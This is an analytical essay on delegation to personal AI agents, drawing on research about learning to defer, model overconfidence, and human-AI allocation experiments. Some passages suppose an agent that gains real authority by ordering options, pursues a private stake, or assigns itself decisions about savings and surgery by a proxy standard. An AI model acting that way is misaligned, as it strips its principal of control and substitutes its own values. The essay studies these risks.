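# Who Decides What to Delegate to a Personal AI Agent

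## The decision about which decisions to keep

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person across their accounts and devices. It can read and answer mail, keep the calendar, compare prices, make bookings and pay for things, even while its user is asleep. The user has to decide which decisions to leave to the agent and which to keep. An agent that decides well in general might also be good at making that choice. Whether the user can keep that choice for themselves, and what reason they would have to, are open questions.

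In late September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, a line of personal AI agents that schedule meetings, arrange travel and help with budgets. Less than a month earlier, Meta had released Muse, which books travel and manages email and quickly drew millions of downloads, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for agents that represent one user across tasks and over time, counts the ability to choose which decisions to delegate as part of human agency, along with the ability to set goals and change course.

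### Mara and her agent

Mara is an invented user with an ordinary set-up, in which an agent handles her mail, calendar, shopping, savings and medical appointments. Before she had the agent, she decided everything herself, such as which running shoes to buy, how much of her salary to save, and whether the dermatologist could wait until March. These are *first-order decisions*, meaning decisions about the world.

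When the agent arrives, Mara has to decide which decisions to leave to it. She lets it reorder household goods up to sixty euros without asking. It may move a dental check-up but may not choose a surgeon, and it may answer mail from shops but not from her sister. Setting these rules is a *meta-decision*, the choice of which first-order decisions, such as which detergent to buy or which surgeon to use, the *principal* keeps and which the agent takes. The principal is the person the agent acts for, here Mara. The *provider* is the company that builds, sells or runs the agent. The agent's *scope* is the set of decisions it may take at a given time. For each kind of decision within its scope, the agent has a *decision right*, which means it may decide without further approval.

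A division that suited Mara in January may not suit her in June. Her income changes, the provider updates the agent, her father falls ill and the medical mail suddenly matters. So at a third level she decides how the division itself comes up for review. She might set aside an hour each quarter, or look at it only after a mistake, or let the agent propose changes when it thinks it has earned them. (Someone also has to choose among those arrangements, and so on upwards; the name for this repetition is the *regress*.)

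So far Mara has been the *allocator*, the one who makes the meta-decision. If she tells the agent to take over whatever it thinks it does better than she does, the agent becomes the allocator, though she is still the principal. A third party, such as the provider, can also be the allocator. OpenAI makes the first allocation for its dots, which start with built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, and users can add their own. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that changing a password or permanently deleting data requires the user's explicit consent, apparently whatever else the user has allowed.

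To allocate the choice of a savings fund well, Mara needs to know how likely she and the agent each are to pick a good one, not which fund is best. Knowing how likely one's own judgment is to be right on a given case is called *metaknowledge*. It differs from good judgment, so a bad investor who knows she is bad will delegate better than a decent one who believes she is brilliant. Metaknowledge matters most for *deferral*, which means passing a particular case to the other party instead of deciding it. Wu and colleagues describe a user who has told a financial agent to buy, but the market has moved and the purchase would now push her portfolio past a limit she chose. They argue that the agent should pause the order and bring the case back to her.

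Suppose Mara has reserved the choice of health insurer for herself. The agent reads forty plans and sends her three, with its preferred plan listed first, and she taps that one. She has *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide. But if she would have tapped whichever plan was listed first, the agent has *real authority*, which is effective control over the outcome. Her tap was then a *ratification*, meaning that she approved a choice the agent had in effect already made.

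The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole introduced the distinction between formal and real authority in 1997. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, applies it to systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs, which can acquire real authority even where managers still sign off on decisions. The paper also notes that economic theories of delegation share the premise that an organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them through incentives, monitoring and internal controls. Mara has very few of these tools. She can't pay her agent a bonus, and she has to do the monitoring herself on a Sunday evening.

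### Setting, approving, reviewing, revoking

Four different things that Mara can do all pass under the name of "staying in control".

| Act | What Mara does | What she has not done |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | Tells the agent it may move check-ups but not choose a surgeon | Looked at any particular appointment |
| Approving a single action | Taps "yes" to moving Tuesday's check-up to Friday | Given the agent any right over the next check-up |
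| Reviewing the scope | Goes through three months of moved appointments and asks whether the rule still suits her | Changed anything yet |
| Revoking | Takes back the right to move appointments | Recovered the slots the agent has already given up |

Approval is the decision users face most often, since current products rely on approval prompts (Muse asks before it sends a message or makes a purchase). A user can approve many actions without deciding what the agent should handle, though the approvals can be mistaken for that decision. Mara could approve two hundred purchases and never consider whether the agent should be choosing the shops. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* separates the two under the headings "Access and permissions" and "Action review and approvals". It has no separate heading for periodically reviewing the whole division of decisions between user and agent, though a user could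 presumably do that in the permission settings.

*Revocation*, taking back a decision right that one has handed over, can vary independently of scope, though the two are easy to confuse because both limit the agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with people who let software operate their online accounts, lists them separately when it defines a delegation right as "revocable, identity-preserving, scope-limited, and mode-specific". The scope condition confines the agent to what the account holder may do herself and has authorised. The revocation condition lets her end the arrangement. Without it, according to the paper, delegation starts to look like a transfer of the account. Mara might give her agent broad powers over her savings that she can cancel tonight, or only the power to sell one fund, under a contract that binds her for two years. It isn't obvious which arrangement leaves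 her with more control.

There is some evidence that users distinguish an agent's mistakes from its unauthorised actions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that the students regretted unauthorised actions rather than incorrect output. They gave the agent wide latitude on advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to others before it acted.

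A boundary drawn by subject still leaves many decisions unsettled. People give agents vague instructions, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out, so along with a task they hand over considerable authority over how to do it. If Mara asks for a cheaper phone contract, the agent has to decide whether to haggle, whether to bluff about leaving, and how much of her spending history to reveal. She has delegated all three decisions, probably without having thought about any of them.

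In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI before what they would delegate to it, in everyday life as well as at work. Each respondent judged nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and chose how much of the task an AI should do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Four of the areas correspond roughly to the work of Mara's agent. Communication averaged 2.37, household management 2.09, personal finance 2.07 and physical health 1.95. Answers varied widely around these averages. In finance, 17.0% of answers gave the AI the entire task and 18.7% gave it none.

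Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people judge separately how much work the AI should do, how far a human should stay involved and who has the final say. One respondent, for example, clearly handed over the work but kept the authority, wanting the AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". It is harder to tell how common this is. When the researchers asked in an open question how the AI should do the task, only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or a final say for the human, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself. Many respondents may have taken their own veto for granted, since the researchers didn't ask about it in that question. But these answers give weaker support than the paper's summary suggests for the claim that participants "often" favoured keeping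 oversight or final authority. The researchers also asked people where they would put the boundary, but not who should decide where it goes.

### The power to decide whether to decide

The most common answer is that the human should always decide which decisions to keep and which to delegate. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) supplied the wording for this answer. The paper merged 47 principles for AI, which various bodies had recently published in six documents, under the four headings of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and a new one, explicability. One of the six documents, the Asilomar principles of 2017, already said that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI.

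In discussing autonomy, the paper contrasts patients with people who adopt AI. Patients have the right to decide about their own treatment and typically lose it against their will, when they lack the mental capacity to use it. People who adopt AI give up some of their decisions willingly. The paper therefore argues that people "should always retain the power to decide which decisions to take", and it coins the terms "meta-autonomy" and "decide-to-delegate" for this power. They may cede the freedom to choose where overriding reasons, such as efficacy, outweigh the loss of control, but any delegation should remain "overridable in principle", as when a pilot switches off the autopilot and flies the aircraft.

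The principle gives a person the power to choose which decisions to keep, but using that power depends on much of the relevant knowledge already being in place. A pilot has trained to fly, has the instruments in front of her and knows roughly what the autopilot will do next. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity to decide, and to decide again, is not equally distributed across society. Under explicability, they add that the "decision about who should decide" must draw on knowledge of how the AI would act in our place. For Mara, that means knowing how her agent would answer letters that nobody has written yet.

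I would be wrong to read the principle as purely individual, though.

One of the paper's twenty recommendations is a public assessment, by government, industry and civil society, of which tasks and decisions should not go to AI systems at all. On that view, society would rule out delegating some tasks and decisions before Mara chooses which of the rest to keep.

The argument also has a gap that matters more as agents improve. Floridi and colleagues accept efficacy as a reason to delegate a first-order decision, but they do not explain why it should stop counting when the decision is about what to delegate. They base this exemption on the word "always" and on the intrinsic value of human choice, which they assert "at least for significant decisions". That may be enough, but the passage offers little to persuade someone who doubts it.

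### Delegation as a sequence of decisions

The 2018 principle treats delegation as something a person does and can undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear and establishes trust between the parties. Besides dividing up and handing out the work, somebody has to decide what the other party may do, how closely to watch it and who answers for the result.

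Their framework, a design proposal rather than a working system, lists eleven characteristics of a task that are relevant to these decisions. Several would help Mara. Reordering detergent is easy to check and easy to reverse. A message to her sister is neither, and whether it is good depends on what Mara wants to say. A trade in her savings account is also irreversible, and the framework requires stricter limits for such tasks. It also lets the level of autonomy vary, so an agent with a good record works with little intervention, while an untested one has spending caps and mandatory oversight.

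Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that the meta-decision itself can be delegated. An agent may receive the task of identifying sub-tasks and assigning them to others, "effectively delegating the act of delegation itself". They are describing chains of agents, but nothing technical prevents extending the idea to a user's whole life. They caution that an agent may be able to do a task, and have permission to do it, without knowing enough to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. They therefore propose "meta-permissions", rules about which permissions a delegator in the chain may pass on, with an outside verifier for doubtful cases. Skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at allocating it, which is a reason to doubt both Mara's agent and Mara herself as allocators.

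The framework automatically revokes an agent's rights when its reputation score drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. Users can also withdraw consent at any time, but subject to the terms of the agreement or exit penalties.

Wu and colleagues are firmer on this. Their roadmap runs from agents that automate fragments of a task to agents that decide everything within a delegated domain while people audit afterwards, and at every stage users can revise their goals and revoke the delegation. Their yardstick for progress sits awkwardly with that promise. It is an index,

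$$AOI = U - \lambda P,$$

where $U$ is the value the agent delivers net of its running costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, $P$ is the burden of human oversight, and $\lambda > 0$ is the penalty per unit of burden. $P$ includes supervision time and the frequency of intervention. Take two agents that both deliver $U = 0.6$, with $\lambda = 0.5$ (the numbers are invented). If Mara spends enough time checking on one of them to make $P = 0.4$, it scores 0.4. If she never looks at the other, it scores 0.6. Often that is the right verdict, since nobody buys an agent in order to supervise it. But an hour spent reconsidering the scope counts against the agent just as an hour spent correcting its typing does, and the formula has no term for whether Mara could still take a decision back.

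Now suppose her agent really does shop and handle her savings better than she does, so she lets it do both. After a year of well-chosen appointments, she also gives it most of her medical calendar. Each time, her reason is that it makes that kind of decision better than she does. Then the agent offers to work out which of the remaining decisions she should keep. If its being better was reason enough to delegate the others, why is this decision different?

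## Why a better decider may also be a better allocator

The case for letting Mara's agent choose which decisions she keeps is short.

1. To allocate a decision well, the allocator has to predict whether Mara or the agent would do better on it.
2. The agent makes that prediction better than Mara does.
3. Whoever makes the prediction better should be the allocator.
4. So the agent should be the allocator.

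The claim about prediction has some support, because companies train these systems to predict, and an agent that has handled Mara's mail for three years has a record of more returned shoes and missed deadlines than she remembers. The claim that the better predictor should allocate decisions usually goes unstated. Floridi and colleagues in effect reject it when they hold that people should always keep the power to decide which decisions to take.

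The agent only has to be better than Mara at sorting decisions, much as a triage nurse can send patients to the right surgeon without knowing how to operate. Mara may well know her sister better than any software does, but an agent that allocates well would notice that she is better at handling her sister's birthday and leave it to her.

The economic idea of comparative advantage goes further, because it implies that even a party that is better at everything should leave some tasks to the other and spend its limited time where its lead is largest. That would do little to keep decisions with Mara, since her time is scarce and software can handle a thousand small decisions at once. Under this argument, she keeps a decision only if she is better at it than the agent, judged case by case.

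### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have built the same reasoning into an algorithm. Older systems that could abstain passed a case on when their own confidence fell below a threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that such a threshold ignores who receives the case. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so it passes those to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. Their alternative, which they called *learning to defer*, trains the model on the results of the whole system, including the human.

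Madras and colleagues tested a model that can pass cases to a human, using records of criminal defendants and of patients. A second classifier stood in for the human and had information that the model lacked. In one test, they flipped 30% of the stand-in's answers for one group (younger defendants, for instance), which made it less accurate overall than the model. Using both still gave the best results, because the model learned to pass on more cases from the group where the stand-in was reliable and fewer from the other group.

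Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method the form that later work builds on. It has a predictor, a deferral rule and a joint loss. The predictor $h$ gives an answer $h(x)$ to a case $x$. The deferral rule $r(x)$ equals 0 if the predictor should answer and 1 if the human should. The loss is the probability that whoever answers is wrong:

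$$L(h,r)=P\big(\text{predictor answers and } h(x)\neq y\big)+P\big(\text{human answers and } m\neq y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the right answer and $m$ is the human's answer, and the rule $r$ settles which of the two answers. The best possible rule defers exactly when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_{k}\,P(y=k\mid x),$$

which means that the human is at least as likely to be right as the predictor's best guess.

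Computers can't easily minimise this loss directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "ask the human" as one more possible answer and reward it in training whenever the human got the case right. The predictor and the rule for when to ask are trained together. When data or model size is limited, the predictor can then be less accurate on the cases the human handles well and more accurate on the rest.

Each training example contains the case, the right answer and the human's answer. Human answers are expensive to collect, so Mozannar and Sontag also tried the method with human answers for only 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model to predict where the human errs and used its predictions in place of the missing human answers. The combined system got 96.3% of test images right, while the simulated human, built from crowdworkers' answers, got 95.2% right on its own.

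*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes several more recent methods that reduce the need for human answers, including one that can handle missing answers. *L2CU* (2026) learns from people who each labelled only part of the training data, then adapts to users who were absent from it. A provider with millions of users could presumably do something similar, starting from a model of people in general and adjusting it to Mara.

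That model would still go out of date. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, drop the assumption that a human's reliability stays fixed. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their deferral rule adapts to such changes. On an image task with simulated humans, it was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a rule that ignored time.

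But the system learns whether the human was right only on the cases it defers to them. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers therefore can't detect when the human's judgment improves again. Suppose Mara was careless with money in the year her father was ill, and the agent took over her savings. It may never find out that she is careful again. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback, and they want experts to remain able to override the system.

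### One hundred choices

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Mara faces 100 equally important choices in a year. Seventy are routine, such as which detergent to reorder, and the agent gets 95% of these right while Mara gets 85%. The other thirty are gifts, and the agent gets 60% of these right while Mara gets 80%. If each choice goes to whoever is more often right about that kind of choice, the agent gets 66.5 routine choices right on average and Mara gets 24 gifts right, for a total of 90.5.

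Nobody sorts perfectly, though. Say Mara does the sorting and misplaces a third of each kind, because she likes choosing the detergent herself and lets the agent buy presents when she is tired. Together they then get 64.2 routine choices and 22 gifts right. If the agent does the sorting and misplaces a tenth of each kind, they get 65.8 routine choices and 23.4 gifts right.

| Arrangement | Choices misplaced | Right out of 100 |
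|---|---|---|
| Perfect allocation | None | 90.5 |
| The agent allocates | A tenth of each kind | 89.2 |
| Mara allocates | A third of each kind | 86.2 |
| The agent decides everything | All the gifts | 84.5 |
| Mara decides everything | All the routine choices | 83.5 |

Mara gets three more good decisions a year when the agent does the allocating than when she does it herself. In exchange, she gives up only about nine of the 100 choices, making 34 herself instead of about 43.

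A misplaced routine choice costs a tenth of a right answer and a misplaced gift costs a fifth. If $a$ is the share of routine choices misplaced and $b$ the share of gifts, the number right is

$$R = 90.5 - 7a - 6b.$$

Even a mediocre allocator is useful. A person who misplaces the same share of both kinds of choice does better than she would by leaving everything to the agent, as long as that share is below about 46%. The formula also shows that the result depends heavily on the two error rates. If Mara misplaced only a tenth, she would do exactly as well as the agent, even though the agent is the better decider on seventy choices out of a hundred.

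### Can the agent tell who will do better?

Predicting next month's fares is a travel skill. It differs from predicting whether Mara or the agent will pick the better flight, which requires knowing how well each of them chooses flights. Current models have trouble judging their own abilities.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate whether they would succeed at a task. Every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for Claude models. That counts against assuming that a model's knowledge of its own abilities simply grows with its skill. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their estimates, so their bad choices came from the estimates.

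Models newer than those of 2025 still have this problem. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting, and all of them were too optimistic. The gap between predicted and actual success was 13 to 15 percentage points for the best calibrated model, GLM-5.2, and 38 to 41 points for the worst, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

Command-line work is very different from buying presents, but errors of this size would matter to Mara, who leads the agent by 20 points on gifts. An agent that overrated itself on gifts by 15 points would still hand them to her, but one that overrated itself by 25 would keep all thirty. The total would then drop to 84.5, below what Mara gets from her own careless sorting.

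Some evidence suggests, however, that a better decider may also be a better allocator. In the maze game in *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the three models that were good at mazes alone handed the first move to their human partner about 80% of the time when the human had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. A weak model showed no such selectivity. The human players were four of the paper's authors, though, and a map shows which route is shorter, while nothing comparable shows whose present Mara's sister would prefer.

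Even if the overconfidence went away and both Mara and the agent always knew exactly how sure to be, sorting would still be hard. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study predictors who are *calibrated*, meaning that what they call 80% likely happens 80% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the predictors' stated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, in some settings, do worse than the least accurate predictor, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one.

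A small invented case shows how this can happen. Mara and the agent each forecast whether the recipients of fifteen presents will use them.

- For four presents both say 80%, and the recipients use all four.
- For nine presents both say 30%, and the recipients use three.
- For the last two presents one of them says 80% and the other 30%, and the recipients use neither.

Both forecasters are calibrated. Each gave five presents an 80% chance of being used, and four were used. Each gave the other ten a 30% chance, and three were used. If we treat their forecasts as yes-or-no answers, each forecaster gets 11 of 15 right. Suppose that when they disagree, the surer forecaster decides. A forecast of 80% is surer than one of 30%, which amounts to 70% for "no", so this rule follows the wrong forecaster in both disagreements. It gets only 10 right, fewer than either forecaster alone.

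Someone with a record of both sets of forecasts and the outcomes would see the pattern, go with the pessimist whenever the two disagree, and get 12. Peng and colleagues likewise conclude that good allocation needs either data on how the two parties' judgments relate to each other and to the outcomes, which learning to defer collects, or a guarantee that the parties err independently. Under their theorem, the one safe exception is an arrangement in which one party normally decides and the other steps in only when it is completely certain.

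The agent is much better placed than Mara to keep such a record. This is probably the strongest reason to think it predicts better, and it comes more from keeping records than from intelligence. If Mara could read the record too, the agent would lose some of its advantage.

### Whose standard counts as right

In the learning-to-defer formula, the data includes the right answer $y$. Someone can supply that answer for an image of a cat. For a present, the right answer depends on Mara's standard, and she may not be able to say what that is until months later, if ever, so the agent has to use something it can observe instead.

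Suppose the agent counts a present as right if nobody returns it. By that measure, 85% of its presents and 80% of Mara's succeed (the numbers are again invented), so it chooses all the gifts itself. It records 92 right choices out of 100, but by Mara's standard 84.5 are right, because people may keep presents they never use. Better prediction wouldn't help, since the agent would only predict returns more accurately and be more confident in choosing the gifts itself.

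So an allocator can be more accurate than Mara and still allocate worse by her own values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) works out when accuracy makes up for a difference in values. In its model, the principal is unsure about three properties of the agent: *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are), *alignment* (how close its goals are to hers) and *reach* (which actions and problems it has access to). The model assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, an idealisation that, as the paper acknowledges, neither people nor neural networks meet.

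In one example, Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. Opening it yields 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Bob can rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box, but he also has a private stake. If the box is opened, he receives Alice's payoff plus either 4 or −3, with equal probability.

If Bob shared Alice's payoffs exactly, delegating to him would earn her 2.33 on average, so his information is worth having. With his private stake, he opens some bad boxes and leaves some good ones closed, and her average falls to 1.92, slightly less than she gets alone. These averages follow from the example's set-up. Alice also does better deciding for herself on the score that Herrmann and colleagues use, which counts missed winnings as losses too. If Bob's private stake had been less than 1 in either direction, it would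 have changed none of his choices, and she should have delegated. Some misalignment is therefore tolerable here, but how much depends on the example's numbers.

Reach, meaning the options a decider can act on, can determine whether delegating is worthwhile even when both parties have the same beliefs and values. In another example, Alice has three boxes, while Bob has the same three and two better ones. A random box from her set earns 0.67 on average, and one from his earns 1.90. Similarly, Mara's agent can ask two hundred shops for a price much faster than she could. Greater reach can also make things worse, for instance if the agent enters a high-stakes negotiation that Mara would never have started.

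### One kind of decision or any decision

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish delegating decisions in one context from *universal delegation*, which means being willing to let the agent settle any problem at all. When the two parties share values, universal delegation requires what the paper calls total trust,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t\big]\;\ge\; t \quad\text{for every quantity } X \text{ and every threshold } t,$$

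where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the principal's expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ the agent's. If Mara learns that the agent expects a fund to return at least 4%, she must then expect at least 4% herself, and the same must hold for her blood pressure and her sister's mood.

When Mara's and the agent's values may differ, the condition also covers preferences. If Mara would strictly prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer that option too.

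The proof shows why a single disagreement is enough. Suppose that in one possible state of the agent's beliefs and goals, the agent prefers fund B, but Mara would prefer fund A if she knew of that state. We can then construct a choice between two options that amount to A and B in that state and have the same results as each other in all other circumstances. The agent picks the option that amounts to B, so Mara loses by her own standard if she delegates that choice. This assumes that options can be combined freely in this way, which the paper calls richness. Mara may never face such a contrived choice in real life.

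Delegation within one context requires much less. Suppose the only decision is whether to accept a bet on rain at a price nobody knows yet. Mara thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent will forecast either 60% or 40%, but she believes its forecasts are far too close to 50%, and that rain is certain when it says 60% and impossible when it says 40%. If she heard the forecast, she would disagree with the agent's choice at some prices. For example, if a bet that pays 1 costs 0.90 and the agent forecasts 60%, it declines a bet she would want to take. She should still expect delegating to do at least as well as deciding without the forecast at any price, and better at prices between 0.40 and 0.60.

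Unlike the rain bet, the meta-decision can have any stakes, even though it too is one question, "Mara or the agent?", asked over and over with two possible answers. An agent that may allocate any decision can assign itself the decisions about Mara's savings, her surgeon and her letters to her sister, and then make them as it sees fit. If it judges by its own standard, it will hand a decision back only when it expects Mara to do better by that standard.

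So Mara seems to need nearly as much agreement in values to accept all of the agent's allocations as to accept all of its decisions. She can accept less accuracy, since the agent may return cases where she knows more. An open-ended power to allocate is therefore close to universal delegation. Letting the agent choose which household orders under sixty euros to ask her about is much more like the rain bet, and the competence argument is strong there.

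Someone who likes the open-ended version could answer that Mara doesn't need to trust the agent with every conceivable problem, only to come out ahead on the problems she is likely to meet. Herrmann and colleagues have a criterion for this, in which it is rational to delegate when

$$S_{\mu_{\text{delegate}}}(D_A)\;\le\; S_{\mu_{\text{self}}}(D_{\pi}).$$

$S$ is expected losses minus expected gains, so lower is better. $D_A$ and $D_{\pi}$ are the agent's and the principal's ways of deciding, and the two $\mu$'s describe the problems each would face. By this test, even a broad power to allocate might be beneficial in an ordinary year, as it is in the hundred choices.

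However, that calculation gave all the choices equal stakes. Choosing the wrong surgeon can do more harm than a year of good decisions about detergent can make up for. The mix of problems may also change once the agent allocates, because it can take on matters that Mara would never have got round to, and its record from last year is weak evidence of how well it would handle those.

Mara could also learn from experience whether to delegate. In a longer version of the paper, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat delegation as a repeated gamble in which the principal tries both deciding and delegating, tracks the results and shifts towards whichever works better. They report that simulations mostly settle on the right policy, but that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Mara can learn this way whether the agent sorts household orders well, but not who should choose her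 surgeon. That favours giving the agent limited power to allocate, but someone has to set the limits, and the agent might be better at that too.

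## Experiments comparing human and machine allocators

In August 2018, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people and an image classifier divide the same hundred pictures between them (*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, 2022). In one condition the person chose who would label each picture, and in another the classifier chose. The team first reported the two main studies, which had 902 participants, in a 2019 working paper.

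The pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and showed everyday objects and animals. For each picture, participants chose one of ten labels, each illustrated with thirteen example photos. They were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned a fixed fee plus five cents per correct answer. The classifier was GoogLeNet Inception v3, a neural network trained on ImageNet.

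In the first study, 149 people labelled all the pictures alone. Another 154 could click a button to hand any picture to the classifier. They knew its overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, and they earned the same for its correct answers as for their own. In the third arrangement, the classifier decided which pictures to hand to a person. It gives each possible answer a score that serves as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. It handed over a picture when its highest score for that picture was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

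| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 71.7% |
| The classifier alone | 77.0% |
| The person allocates | 74.0% |
| The classifier allocates | 87.0% |
| Perfect allocation | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did about two points better than people who couldn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and they did worse than the classifier alone. When the classifier allocated the pictures, the pair did ten points better than the classifier alone. Only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the classifier alone, so even people who were bad at labelling pictures were useful partners.

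However, the 146 people in that condition labelled all hundred pictures, and the researchers worked out afterwards which answers the classifier's rule would have used. This is a fair way to measure accuracy, but it doesn't show how people would react to software that decides which questions they get. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that such software reduces people's control. The researchers also wrote the rule and took its threshold from the group that worked alone.

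### Why a good rule helped so little

A typical participant working alone mislabelled about 28 pictures, and the classifier would have got roughly 18 of those right. Someone who knew in advance which pictures she would get wrong could therefore have delegated those and reached 89.9% accuracy, the score for a perfect allocation. People fell far short of this, perhaps because they had no good rule for delegating, disliked handing work to a machine, or couldn't tell which pictures they would get wrong.

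A second study, with 453 new participants, tested these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked. The researchers advised another group to keep a picture only when their certainty was 4. For a third group, software applied the same rule automatically.

The first group delegated 13.1% of the pictures, the advised group 34.2% and the automatic group 33.5%. Accuracy rose much less, from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule. Only the automatic rule gave a statistically significant improvement over free delegation, and neither the advised group nor the automatic group did significantly better than the classifier labelling all hundred pictures alone.

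Dislike of algorithms doesn't explain this well, because people who learned the rule delegated far more, and they delegated the pictures they found difficult. But they often misjudged which pictures were difficult. Average certainty followed average accuracy for pictures that at least 70% of people labelled correctly when working alone, but the two were practically unrelated for the 41 harder pictures. Fügener and colleagues therefore attribute the poor delegation to a lack of metaknowledge. In a later experiment with 289 people, one group saw the right answer, their own answer and the classifier's answer after every picture. That group delegated about as often as the group without feedback (12.4% against 12.0%) and was no more accurate.

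The working paper somewhat overstates its case when it concludes that people couldn't assess their own capabilities. In the group that delegated freely, people were right on 87% of the pictures they kept with a certainty of 4, and on 43% of those they kept with a certainty of 1. They knew quite a lot about their limits, though not enough to pick the right hard pictures to delegate. People in the automatic group reported higher certainty whatever the difficulty, possibly because some wanted to keep control by stopping the software from taking pictures away from them.

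### Experts who learned to doubt themselves

Explanations can improve metaknowledge. In the first of two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents were asked to predict the listing prices of four flats. They could delegate any flat to a pricing model, but had to decide before seeing its prediction. A randomly chosen group first saw charts showing how living space, year of construction and other features generally affected the model's predictions.

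Agents who saw no charts expected to price 54.2% of the flats to within 10%, but managed 10.8%. Those who saw the charts expected 43.7% and managed 14.4%, which isn't a significant improvement in skill. But they delegated 54% of the flats instead of 41%, and were better at choosing which ones to delegate. The average error across delegated and undelegated flats fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. The charts brought no such gain when agents had to choose before seeing a flat's details, which suggests that the charts helped agents recognise the particular flats they would misprice.

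Even so, the model alone had an average error of only about €114,000, so the agents who saw the charts would have done better by delegating everything. A perfect allocator would have reduced the error to €92,000. Better metaknowledge made these experts better allocators, but not good enough to justify keeping that role on accuracy alone.

In the second experiment, finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay thirty loans. Explanations cut the workers' average overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points. With explanations, they delegated 59.1% of the loans instead of 53.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. Confidence fell mainly among people who found the model's logic unlike their own. It fell most on loans that people usually misjudged, but it also fell from 69.8% to 66.2% on loans that 80.5% of people had judged correctly in an earlier test.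 Making people somewhat less confident on both kinds of loans helps those who start out too confident, but it might lead people who already doubt themselves too much to delegate decisions they should keep.

Other information can change how much people delegate without making them better at it. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 240 people predicted strangers' incomes. People who saw how incomes were distributed in the data delegated less, and people who saw how accurate the AI was for different groups delegated more. Their results with the AI improved significantly only when they had both kinds of information. If Mara's agent shows her how often it succeeds at each kind of purchase, she may well delegate more purchases without necessarily getting better at choosing which ones to delegate.

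### Divisions set in advance

Mara's sixty-euro limit on household orders saves her from choosing case by case. Researchers have rarely tested arrangements like this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Only three of the experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to the human and the AI in advance. On average, those combinations outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative.

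In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Across all the experiments, humans and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. They did 0.46 standard deviations better when the human was the stronger of the two and 0.54 worse when the AI was. In one set of experiments, for example, an AI correctly spotted 73% of fake hotel reviews, people spotted 55%, and people using the AI spotted 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI also got 73% right, but people got 81%, and together they got 90%.

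Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This would be evidence from human allocators that a better decider is a better allocator. But it is a hypothesis about the results of other people's experiments, which didn't test it. Those experiments also involved people taking advice, which differs from handing over a decision without seeing the answer.

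### Whether current models know their limits

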